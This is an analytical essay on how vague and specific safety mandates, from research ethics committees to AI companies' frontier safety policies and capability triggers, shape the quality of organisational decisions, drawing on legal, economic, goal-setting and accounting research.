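# Vague and Specific Safety Mandates and the Quality of Decisions Inside Organisations

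## What a safety mandate is, and how to judge the decisions made under it

A safety mandate is an instruction, written or implicit, that gives a person or group inside an organisation the task of preventing harm and any powers that come with it. Universities and hospitals give such mandates to the committees that review research on human beings, and companies give them to the teams that defend their computer systems. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models have also written them into published safety policies. Some mandates consist of one broad phrase, while others specify a condition and the action to take when it is met.

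Three real instructions show how much safety mandates vary in how specific they are. US research regulations, published online in the government's eCFR, allow a review committee to approve a study only if the risks to participants are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits" and to the importance of the knowledge the study may yield. OpenAI's Charter says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much narrower test. If a model can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. By August 2026 the company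 was rewriting that framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The biological test is an if-then trigger, a commitment to take a stated action if someone observes a stated condition. The ability it describes is a capability threshold, the usual term in AI companies' policies for a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection.

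### The parts of specificity

Ranking these instructions from vague to specific is hard because a single instruction can be exact about some matters and omit others. It helps to break each instruction into six parts: the condition that calls for action, the evidence that settles whether it holds, the action, the person who decides, the deadline, and the exceptions.

| Part | Research regulation | OpenAI's mission | OpenAI's biological trigger |
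|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Risks out of proportion to benefits | AGI that fails to benefit everyone | Real help to a novice making a known threat |
| Evidence | The committee's own weighing | No mention | Test results plus "holistic judgment" |
| Action | Approve, demand changes or reject | No mention | Safeguards before release, and security controls |
| Who decides | A majority at a committee meeting | No mention | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice |
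| Deadline | Yearly re-review of many studies; no limit on the first decision | No mention | Before release |
| Exceptions | A list of exempt kinds of research | No mention | Possible adjustment if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards |

The research regulation's main standard is that risks be "reasonable", and it gives no number for how much risk that allows. Its procedural rules are much more detailed. A committee must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns lie outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution, and a member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. The regulation also sets one clear limit on the committee's remit, the range of decisions its mandate covers. Members should not count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research, such as effects on public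 policy, among the risks.

OpenAI's trigger works the opposite way. Its condition is concrete enough that two people could argue usefully about whether a given model meets it, but the evidence is looser. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have crossed the line, and can follow them with slower studies by human experts. It then decides whether the model meets the condition partly by judging all the available evidence. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves somebody to decide what is sufficient. The escape clause, the provision that lets an organisation depart from its own commitment, is more precise. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after a rival's unprotected release only if it has rigorously confirmed the release, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly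 acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival.

A drastic action can also depend on a very loose condition. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, adding only that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The passage does not specify who would estimate that chance. In a newer example, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes a numerical yardstick for AI that speeds up AI research (roughly, a doubling of the expected rate of progress). Yet the company wrote there that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

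The mission sentence states a goal and leaves everything else open, so its exact wording matters a lot. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. An employee citing the mission against a risky launch must now argue that the launch fails to "benefit" humanity, and a colleague can answer that delay fails to benefit humanity too.

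### Binding and advisory authority

How specific a mandate is is a poor guide to how much power comes with it. A body with binding authority can stop a project by itself, while one with advisory authority can only recommend. The research committee has binding power even though its test is vague. University officials may turn down a study that the committee has approved, but under the regulation in the eCFR they may not approve one that it has not. A dean who thinks the committee's idea of "reasonable" is absurd can complain or ask it to reconsider, but the study cannot start without the committee's approval.

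At OpenAI, the test is more specific and the reviewers have less power. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It then recommends a course of action to the chief executive or their delegate, who makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI says that leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

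This makes "binding" ambiguous when applied to company policies. OpenAI's framework also defined a higher level, Critical, which requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced the company's first model at that level for cybersecurity. The wording binds the company, but its leaders, who would bear the commercial cost of a halt, have the final say on whether the facts call for one, and the advisers cannot force them to conclude that they do.

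### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have older terms for part of this distinction, "rules" and "standards". Most of a rule's content is settled before a case arises, as in "repair the flaw within 90 days", while a standard, such as "repair it within a reasonable time", leaves the content to whoever decides the case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares them by cost. Rules usually cost more to create because the drafter has to work out the answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use because people must interpret them when deciding how to act, and an adjudicator must later interpret them again. Kaplow argued that when people can cheaply find out what a rule requires of them, their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule than it would a standard whose content is determined only after they act.

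A safety reviewer often supplies that content earlier than a court would, before the study runs or the product ships. The researcher still has to design the study without knowing what the committee will find reasonable, so much of the burden Kaplow describes remains. His argument also suggests that rules are more useful where similar cases recur, because an organisation drafts a rule once but has to interpret a vague standard in every case. A university committee sees many similar protocols in a year. An AI company may have only a few new frontier models to judge, each unlike the last, so a detailed rule would save it less work. It may still have other reasons to write one, such as wanting to settle the matter before a launch date is close.

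The word "specific" also covers two properties that Kaplow (2012) separates in *General Characteristics of Rules*: how finely a command distinguishes between cases, and when somebody supplies the detail. A rule can be very crude, such as a ban on all research with children, and a standard can come with a long list of factors to weigh. Crude rules are both overinclusive, catching some safe conduct, and underinclusive, missing some harmful conduct. Triggers based on a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for the harm itself, clearly have this problem. A stop tied to a test score will hold back a harmless model that scores well and let through a dangerous one whose skill the test did not cover.

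### Three settings

In the US, research on human beings that is covered by the federal regulations needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), which most other countries call a research ethics committee. The board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. It can also suspend or end a study that departs from its requirements or that has caused participants unexpected serious harm. Under an expedited procedure for low-risk studies, one experienced reviewer can approve a study, but only a full meeting of the board can reject it.

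A corporate security team protects a company's systems and data against intruders and against careless or hostile insiders. Its powers come mostly from management, so they vary by firm. A strong team can refuse someone access, hold back a software change until it is reviewed, or cut a compromised machine off the network, while a weak one files a report and waits for the engineers. The security practices that OpenAI requires for models at its High level include both specific and vague instructions. Changes to critical infrastructure should have approval from more than one person, but for known vulnerabilities the company asks for "consistent patching" without setting a deadline.

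A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Each developer still defines its own thresholds.

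The evidence on these settings is uneven. Researchers have compared many ethics committees' verdicts on the same study, and security teams leave dated records of what they found and when it was fixed. But the public learns about decisions inside AI companies mainly from the companies' own statements and the press.

### What makes a decision good

Agreement is the natural place to start measuring. Give the same case to several reviewers who do not confer, and count how often their verdicts match. Unwanted variation between judgments of the same case is called noise. The raw count flatters reviewers who nearly always say yes. If committees approve 90 per cent of studies, two of them deciding by lottery at that rate would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for joint approvals plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint rejections). Statisticians therefore often correct for chance with a measure called kappa:

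κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 85 per cent, kappa in this example is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The rate of disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error rate. If a case has one right answer and two reviewers split on it, exactly one of them is wrong, so if 30 per cent of pairs split, at least 15 per cent of the individual verdicts must be mistaken. This doesn't apply where local facts justify different answers, as when a hospital without intensive care rightly refuses a trial that a larger one accepts. High agreement does not guarantee a low error rate, because reviewers can make the same mistakes. Two committees that approve everything will always agree. Under the US regulation in the eCFR, institutions that cooperate on a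 study must, with some exceptions, rely on a single IRB for the part they conduct in the United States. This removes conflicting verdicts, which are the easiest way to notice that one committee has made a mistake.

Agreement therefore has to be used alongside other measures. Two of these count errors: harms missed, where reviewers let a dangerous project through, and safe projects blocked. Both are hard to observe, because severe harms are rare and may surface years later, and a project that never ran has no outcome to examine. Delay is much easier to measure, in days from submission to decision, but the count doesn't distinguish three weeks usefully spent building a missing safeguard from three weeks wasted in a queue.

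The last measure is whether someone else can follow the decision and check it afterwards. IRBs do fairly well on this, at least on paper. A board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. Its minutes must record the votes, the basis for any rejection or required change, and a summary of disputed points, and federal officials can inspect them. OpenAI promised to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning and to let employees request a summary, but outsiders can check much less because its public disclosures may leave out sensitive material.

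### Vetoes, neglect or both

A broad mandate to keep things safe could lead to arbitrary vetoes, which are refusals, delays or burdensome conditions that depend more on who reviewed the case than on its risk. In the measures above, these would appear as low agreement and blocked safe projects. The mandate could also be neglected, changing no decisions because colleagues bypass it, executives overrule it, or everyone complies in form only. Neglect is harder to detect, since a body that never stops anything can look consistent and quick until a harm gets through. A third possibility is that the same broad wording produces both outcomes, depending on what power the reviewers hold and whose project they are reviewing.

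If-then triggers must be judged by the same measures. A clear threshold may help reviewers agree and avoid arguing about whether to act at all. But it can still stop the wrong projects if its proxy is poor, or stop none if the people who decide whether the condition has been met are reluctant to find that it has.

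## Theory: why a vague mandate could produce vetoes, neglect or both

The same gap in an instruction can cause both vetoes and neglect. "Keep launches safe" doesn't specify how much benefit is worth giving up to avoid a given harm. Whoever decides has to make that judgement, and it tends to depend on whether they would personally suffer the harm or the lost benefit. Two sincere people can reach very different answers, as some arithmetic with invented numbers shows.

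### One launch and two deciders

Suppose a launch brings benefits worth 10 and a failure would cost 1,000, counting everyone affected. If the chance of failure is p, the expected harm is 1,000p, so blocking the launch pays when p is above 1 per cent. Now suppose the person deciding feels only a share b of the lost benefit and a share h of the harm. That person blocks when p is above

p* = (b × 10) / (h × 1,000)

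A safety reviewer who would take all the blame for a failure (h = 1) but bears only a tenth of the lost benefit (b = 0.1) blocks a launch when the chance of failure exceeds 0.1 per cent. A product manager who bears all the lost benefit (b = 1) but only a tenth of the harm (h = 0.1), perhaps because blame would spread across several departments, blocks it only above 10 per cent, yet both can honestly claim to be keeping launches safe.

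When the risk is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer or the manager has the final say. At a risk of 0.5 per cent, the reviewer's veto gives up an expected gain of 5. At 5 per cent, the manager's approval brings an expected loss of 40. In this example, a wrong veto gives up an expected gain of at most 9, while a wrong launch can bring an expected loss of 90. Wrong vetoes could still do more damage in total if most launches carry little risk.

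The reviewer's vetoes, already too cautious, also become arbitrary once reviewers differ. A colleague who feels half the lost benefit, perhaps because she used to run launches herself, blocks only above 0.5 per cent, so a launch with a 0.3 per cent risk passes or fails depending on which of them reviews it. Their estimates of the risk will differ as well. Few people can tell 0.05 per cent from 0.2 per cent by reading a proposal, yet the cautious reviewer would approve a launch at the first figure and block it at the second.

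Writing "block above 1 per cent" into the mandate would settle the dispute about weights but leave the estimate open, and a manager who wants the launch could submit an estimate of 0.9 per cent. Another remedy is to make the decider feel the benefit and the harm in equal proportion (b = h). The threshold then returns to 1 per cent however vague the mandate is, so vague wording does damage only when combined with unequal stakes.

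### Who really decides

The example assumes that the person with the final say uses it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a subordinate looks for projects and a superior may overrule him. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder. An informed superior picks her own favourite project, worth B to her. If she is uninformed and he is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

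E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

In this model, a safety board can be the superior and the engineers the subordinate. If the board understands one proposal in five for itself, it controls that fifth and depends on the engineers for the rest, even though it could legally refuse any of them. Aghion and Tirole showed that a superior with too many subordinates loses control in this way, and that she investigates less thoroughly when decisions are urgent. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking at all, so a binding mandate can end up ignored even though nobody defies it.

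However, the rubber-stamping result in the basic model assumes that even a self-serving proposal leaves the superior better off on average than no project. This assumption fits safety work badly, because a safety reviewer may gain almost nothing from a launch and lose a great deal from a failure. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case in a footnote, where one of the possible projects would hurt the superior and the subordinate can prove which one. The superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate rules that project out. For a new kind of AI system, such proof may not exist, and a reviewer who follows the same logic will keep refusing. An uninformed reviewer can therefore end up approving everything or refusing everything, depending on what she expects from a typical launch.

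Formal power also affects how much the reviewer learns. In the model, a subordinate shares what he already knows only if he expects to gain more from his superior making an informed choice than he loses by giving up influence. When their interests are far apart, he keeps quiet. A product team that expects a veto has the same reason to disclose little, and a vague mandate makes this easier because it doesn't list what the team must hand over. This silence could make reviewers more suspicious, which would lead teams to disclose even less.

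Dividing the mandate among several reviewers has no predictable effect. According to Aghion and Tirole, conflicting interests among superiors may make a veto by one of them more likely, but in more collegial bodies a subordinate may play them off against each other. A company that asks its legal, security and ethics teams to "keep this safe" could get either result.

They also point out that a superior with many subordinates may deliberately build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, because constant interference discourages initiative. People also hold back projects they know will be rejected. A low veto rate may therefore mean neglect, sensible restraint or successful deterrence.

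### Why an organisation might want the mandate to stay vague

Economists tend to treat vague wording as something the drafter chose after weighing its advantages and disadvantages. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave a less flattering explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that many organisations survive less by producing measurable results than by having the offices, professions and procedures that outsiders expect. These expectations often conflict with the daily work, so organisations cope by "decoupling", or loosening the connection between the formal structure and what people actually do. Managers make goals "ambiguous or vacuous" and turn inspection into ceremony. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

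If this is right, the mandate may be vague because vagueness suits management. A company that needs to show regulators a safety team and also launch on time can do both if the team's goal is too vague for anyone to check. More precise wording would not help much, because the managers who benefited from the vague goal would also control its replacement.

Precise rules can become ceremonial too. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that a sick worker must see a doctor who uses accepted procedures, and that it matters less whether the treatment works. Similarly, an organisation can comply with the specific instruction "Hold a safety review before every launch" by showing an inspector that the review took place, without showing that it changed anything. A trigger offers more protection when it specifies the action that must follow, such as stopping the launch, than when it specifies only a procedure.

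Lauren Edelman's 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* applied similar reasoning to law. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what it meant and measure their own compliance. Edelman argued that they responded with visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies, that signalled compliance whether or not hiring changed.

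US law in several fields reduces or removes a firm's liability if the firm can demonstrate an "effective" internal compliance system. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec found little evidence that these systems reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not deter it. She studied forbidden conduct, often by people who profit from it, so her findings may transfer poorly to engineers who would be glad to hear about a hazard. They apply more directly to a safety team whose advice would cost its own company money.

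Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations are effective overall. They thought a shared display of good faith might bind people to the organisation's larger purposes and serve those purposes better in the long run. For example, a nurse who believes in "protect participants" may do more than any checklist requires.

### What a trigger changes

In the earlier example, a launch is worth 10 and a failure costs 1,000. If 20 of 1,000 launches would certainly fail and nobody can tell which by looking, each launch carries a 2 per cent risk of failure. The cautious reviewer blocks all of them, while the manager approves them all.

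A third possibility is a trigger that stops any launch whose test score crosses a threshold. The test is a proxy for danger. It flags 80 per cent of the dangerous launches and 5 per cent of the safe ones, so the trigger stops 16 dangerous launches, misses 4 and also stops 49 safe ones. The table compares this trigger with the two human deciders and shows two ways it might deteriorate.

| Who or what decides | Dangerous launches let through | Safe launches blocked | Net value |
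|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, approving everything | 20 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Reviewer, blocking everything | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| Trigger with a fresh proxy | 4 | 49 | +5,350 |
| Trigger with an ageing proxy | 10 | 98 | −1,080 |
| Trigger that teams have learned to get under | 12 | 49 | −2,570 |

The fresh trigger does much better than either person, though it falls short of the 9,800 that perfect knowledge would bring. It will be unpopular, because three-quarters of the launches it stops are safe and most teams that protest will be right. But a flagged launch has about a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is above even the manager's threshold of 10 per cent. If he believes the figures, he should want to stop it too.

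Of the 935 launches that pass the test, 4 are dangerous, a rate of about 0.43 per cent. That is low enough to justify launching, but more than four times the reviewer's personal limit. If she keeps a broad veto alongside the trigger, she has reason to block all 935. A trigger that only defines when to stop can therefore prevent neglect but still allow arbitrary vetoes. To prevent both, the policy also has to specify what a team is entitled to do after passing the test.

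### Ageing proxies and Goodhart's law

These results depend on how good the proxy is. Suppose that over time the detection rate falls to 50 per cent and the false alarm rate doubles to 10 per cent. The trigger now lets through 10 dangerous launches and blocks 98 safe ones, a worse result than blocking every launch. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged launches are dangerous, so the manager no longer sees a reason to stop them.

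Thresholds on computing power can become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites two legal examples, 10²⁶ operations in a US executive order and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Dangerous models could fall below these thresholds if developers find ways to train them with less computation, and harmless models could exceed them if large training runs become routine. *The California Report* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure, and adds that most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides cases in two. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that regulators require regular updates. Updates help, but each one reopens the debate over which models need scrutiny, which the threshold was meant to settle.

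A proxy can also fail because people respond to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that in monetary policy, a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes the best-known wording of this idea, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the example, suppose the teams behind 8 of the 16 detectable launches learn to lower their scores without making anything safer. The trigger then misses 12 of the 20 and no longer beats a total ban, because with 49 false alarms it can miss at most 9.

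A team that gets its product's score below the limit by removing a dangerous ability has done what the drafters wanted. Problems arise when it is easier to lower the score than to reduce the danger.

The reposted recollection *goodharts law* (2018), apparently by Goodhart himself, describes how authorities that set a target often feel an incentive to show that it has been met. They may change their own behaviour, or hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the outcome. A company that writes, tests and enforces its own threshold has this incentive both as the authority and as the regulated party. Anthropic's risk assessments are one place to look for this pressure.

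One possible defence is to change the threshold over time. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on Basel III, a set of international standards for banks, and argues that fixed thresholds encourage strategic behaviour around them, while developers would find it harder to time releases around thresholds that change. But unless a formula fixed in advance determines the changes, somebody must decide when and how far to move the threshold, which reintroduces discretion.

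Even an accurate test can do harm by drawing attention away from other work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Rewarding a measured task makes the worker put more effort into it and less into tasks that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. A flat wage can be the best contract even when a good measure of one task exists.

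Their main illustration was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity and creative thinking and concentrate on the basic skills on the test. A safety team judged on its threshold tests is similarly tempted to stop looking for dangers that have no test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy was to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. For safety, that suggests having one group run the tests and a second group, with a broad remit and not judged on a score, look for whatever the tests miss.

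### The case for leaving it vague

The trigger's good results depended on its designers knowing what to test for. Suppose nobody foresaw the dangers in half of the 20 dangerous launches. The test isn't designed to detect such dangers, so it flags these launches at the same 5 per cent rate as safe ones. It then catches 8 or 9 of the 20, which again makes it worse than a total ban, although it detects the foreseen dangers as well as before. A reviewer with a broad mandate can act on a new danger the day somebody notices it, whereas one bound by a closed list would have to request a new rule while the launch went ahead.

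Aghion and Tirole assumed that nobody can describe the possible projects in advance, which is a deeper problem than leaving an item off a list. The contract can therefore only settle who will decide. This assumption fits much frontier research. "Protect participants" contains very little instruction, but it gives a committee authority over questions that no one can yet formulate.

Vagueness also protects against gaming, because a team cannot go right up to a limit if it does not know exactly where the limit is. But the same uncertainty may lead cautious teams to abandon good work and bold teams to go ahead in the hope of a lenient reviewer.

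Drafting a rule also takes time, so Kaplow's point about recurring cases implies that a rule saves time overall only if it is used often enough. A rule that takes 100 hours to write and saves 5 hours of interpretation per case recovers the drafting time after 20 cases. If it goes out of date after 10 cases, it will have saved only 50 hours.

These arguments are strong, and they seem decisive for dangers that nobody has identified. But they assume that the person deciding understands the project, is affected by both the harm and the lost benefit, and has enough power to be heard. If any of these conditions is missing, the decision becomes a contest between the reviewer and the manager again. A mixed design might keep much of the benefit. A trigger would set the minimum, and a reviewer could also stop a launch that passes it if she named the danger the test missed and gave her evidence. This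 would let her act on a real surprise without letting her block 935 launches out of general unease.

### Predictions

The theories lead to some fairly definite expectations, which evidence from experiments and organisations could contradict.

- Reviewers with binding power and little stake in a project's success should refuse or burden safe projects, and their verdicts on the same case should differ. High agreement, after correction for chance, would count against this.
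- Advisory reviewers should lose more often as deadlines approach and as the commercial stakes rise. A record of executives accepting costly advice just before a launch would be evidence that broad mandates can work without formal power.
- Specific wording should reduce disagreement about what to do more than disagreement about whether the condition holds. Laboratory tests can isolate this by changing only the instruction.
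- Triggers should work best where cases recur and mistakes soon come to light, as with known software flaws. They should do worse for rare and novel dangers. Deadlines should speed up the work they cover, possibly at the expense of work they do not.
- If Meyer and Rowan are right, an organisation that answers only to itself will tend to reinterpret, weaken or rewrite a trigger when it first becomes expensive. An expensive stop that the organisation carries out as written would be the clearest evidence against them.

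## Controlled experiments on vague and specific instructions

Researchers can test the effect of an instruction's wording by giving comparable people the same task and changing only the wording. Psychologists who test goals and plans this way usually find that specific wording works better. But accounting researchers who test financial rules have found that a precise rule can make people behave worse when they profit from one of the possible answers.

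### Specific goals and "do your best"

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built goal-setting theory on experiments that gave one group a specific, difficult target and told another only to "do your best". *The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (Latham and Baldes, 1975) tested the theory on logging-truck drivers. When asked to do their best, the drivers loaded their trucks to about 60 per cent of the legal maximum weight. After they received a target of 94 per cent, their loads rose to about 90 per cent.

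Mento, Steel and Karren, in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, pooled research published mainly between 1966 and 1984. They found strong support for the advantage of specific hard goals over general goals, "do best" instructions or no goal. Locke and Latham (2002), in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, put the advantage at a Cohen's d of between 0.42 and 0.80 across several such analyses. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At 0.42, the average person with a specific goal outperforms about 66 per cent of the comparison group, and at 0.80 about 79 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

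These comparisons change two things at once, because the specific goals were also hard. Locke and Latham accept that specificity alone does not necessarily raise performance. Where people control the outcome, it reduces the variation in their performance, because they no longer each decide what "best" means. For a safety mandate, this consistency matters more than the gain in output. But a specific goal that is too easy could bring everyone to the same low level, so a lax threshold may produce decisions that are consistent but protect people poorly.

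Specific goals can also do harm. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues collected cases in which people hit a target but neglected other concerns. Ford, for example, wanted to quickly produce a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. Ordóñez and colleagues argued that managers skipped safety checks to meet those goals, and the resulting Ford Pinto could catch fire when struck from behind.

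Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and neglecting a large body of controlled research. The complaint is fair about Ford, since one disaster is little evidence of how often goals cause disasters. It is less convincing against an experiment that two of the critics had already run with a colleague. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked students to make words from sets of letters and score their own work. Students who missed a specific goal overstated their results more often than students told to do their best, especially when they had fallen just short. An AI company is in a similar position, with far more money involved, when it scores its own model and the result is close to a threshold it set itself.

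### If-then plans and when they fail

An implementation intention is a personal if-then plan, such as "if I finish lunch, then I will go for a walk". Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 independent tests and found that people who added such a plan to a goal did better than people with the goal alone (d = 0.65). The average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of those without one.

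Later estimates are smaller. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer published an analysis of 642 tests in 2024, and The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives its overall average effect as 0.36, or 0.27 for changes in behaviour. Studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which inflates such averages. One correction for this bias lowered the overall average only to 0.35, but another lowered it to 0.15, at which the average person who planned does better than only 56 per cent of those who did not. Self-reports may also exaggerate the benefits of planning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites work by Presseau and colleagues in which planning had effects of 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured health behaviour and 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported behaviour.

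The benefit in everyday life depends heavily on the action. The table compares the screening and voting trials described in The Behavioral Scientist with a vaccination trial and the gym experiment in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*.

| Planned action | People | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending cervical screening | 114 women at an English medical practice | 69% | 92% |
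| Getting a flu shot, planning the date | Employees who received a mailing | 33.1% | 34.6% (not statistically significant) |
| Getting a flu shot, planning the date and time | Employees who received a mailing | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| Voting in a primary election | 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Visiting a gym over two weeks | 877 people at a private gym | Recorded past visits instead | No increase |

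The vaccination trial is especially useful because it varied how specific the plan was. Vaccination rose clearly when people wrote down both a date and a time, but the gain was doubtful when they wrote down only a date. The effect in the screening trial looks very large, but the women were already keen to attend, and only half of those who received the questionnaire returned it. In the gym study, people had to repeat the action many times, and a single planning session did not help.

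If-then plans seem to require motivation. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, in *Goal Implementation*, reported that an if-then plan does not help when the underlying goal is weak, and in the 2024 analysis plans worked better for highly motivated people. In all these trials, the person who made the plan also carried it out. In a company, the people who write a trigger into policy may care more about the goal than the executives who must later act on it. Psychology offers little reason to expect that if-then wording will give those executives a commitment they lack.

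A plan can also lead to mistakes when people do want to follow it. *More than planned* (Bieleke et al., 2018) found that planners gave the planned response more readily both in the situation they had planned for and in similar ones, which helped when the response was right and hurt when it was wrong. In one experiment, planners were also at a disadvantage in situations that looked different from the planned one but required the same response. These two problems resemble the errors of a poor proxy, which covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should cover.

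The condition in the plan must also be recognisable. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, counted an intervention as if-then planning only if it had a cue that people could perceive, a response they could carry out directly, and a clear link between the two. They excluded ten articles on eating fruit and vegetables because the procedure looked more like ordinary planning. The remaining 12 comparisons, with 2,399 participants, showed a self-reported gain of 0.29 portions a day.

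Many safety triggers would fail this test. Feeling hungry in the office is a perceivable cue, but experts need weeks of testing to conclude that a model can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a weapon. The Behavioral Scientist points out that "if I have time, then I will study" leaves the hardest decision unresolved. "If the model is dangerous, then we will stop" does too. A test score is much closer to a perceivable cue, which is a reason to use one even though proxies have weaknesses.

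### Precise and vague rules

The evidence is more divided on rules than on goals and plans. Goals and plans help people do what they already want to do, while rules often have to restrain people who would rather do something else.

In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), Feldman and Teichman gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of one hypothetical scenario. The expected penalty for breaking the law was always the same, but the uncertainty about punishment came from patchy enforcement of a clear law in some versions and from the law's own imprecision in others. Participants were less inclined to comply when the law itself was imprecise, apparently because ambiguity lets people decide that what they want to do is allowed.

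Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, tested whether specific instructions make people do the minimum. They asked participants to edit a document and varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they appealed to good faith, and whether somebody would monitor the work. They expected detail combined with monitoring to improve compliance but damage performance and trust, and detail combined with good faith to do better. Detailed instructions improved performance compared with the vague standard. But people need guidance when editing, so the result may not hold for experts who know more than the person writing the instructions.

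The accounting experiments suggest the opposite. They usually involve a company that leases equipment and must decide whether to record the lease as an asset and a debt or keep it off the balance sheet. Keeping it off makes the company look healthier. A precise standard might require the company to record the lease if the term exceeds 75 per cent of the equipment's useful life. A less precise one might use the phrase "the major part" instead of a percentage.

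In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked chief financial officers to choose an accounting treatment under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those who applied the less precise standard were less likely to choose the flattering treatment. They also agreed with one another more, which is evidence against the expectation that specific wording makes decisions more consistent.

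The likely explanation is that people worry about justifying themselves. Under a precise rule, a finance officer can show that he complied. Under a vaguer one, he has to imagine defending his choice to an auditor or regulator who may disagree. If most officers imagine that conversation similarly, this could also explain why they agreed more.

Other evidence fits this account. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, cites research by Imhoff and Thomas which found that after US standard-setters introduced a precise lease rule, companies that had relied heavily on the kind of lease it covered shifted towards the kind that stayed off the balance sheet. The paper also describes an experiment by Peytcheva in which participants looked at a picture that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit and earned more for calling it a rabbit. The wording of the guidelines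 made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under the principle-based guidelines. In another experiment, by Psaros and Trotman, the vaguer standard had only a marginal advantage.

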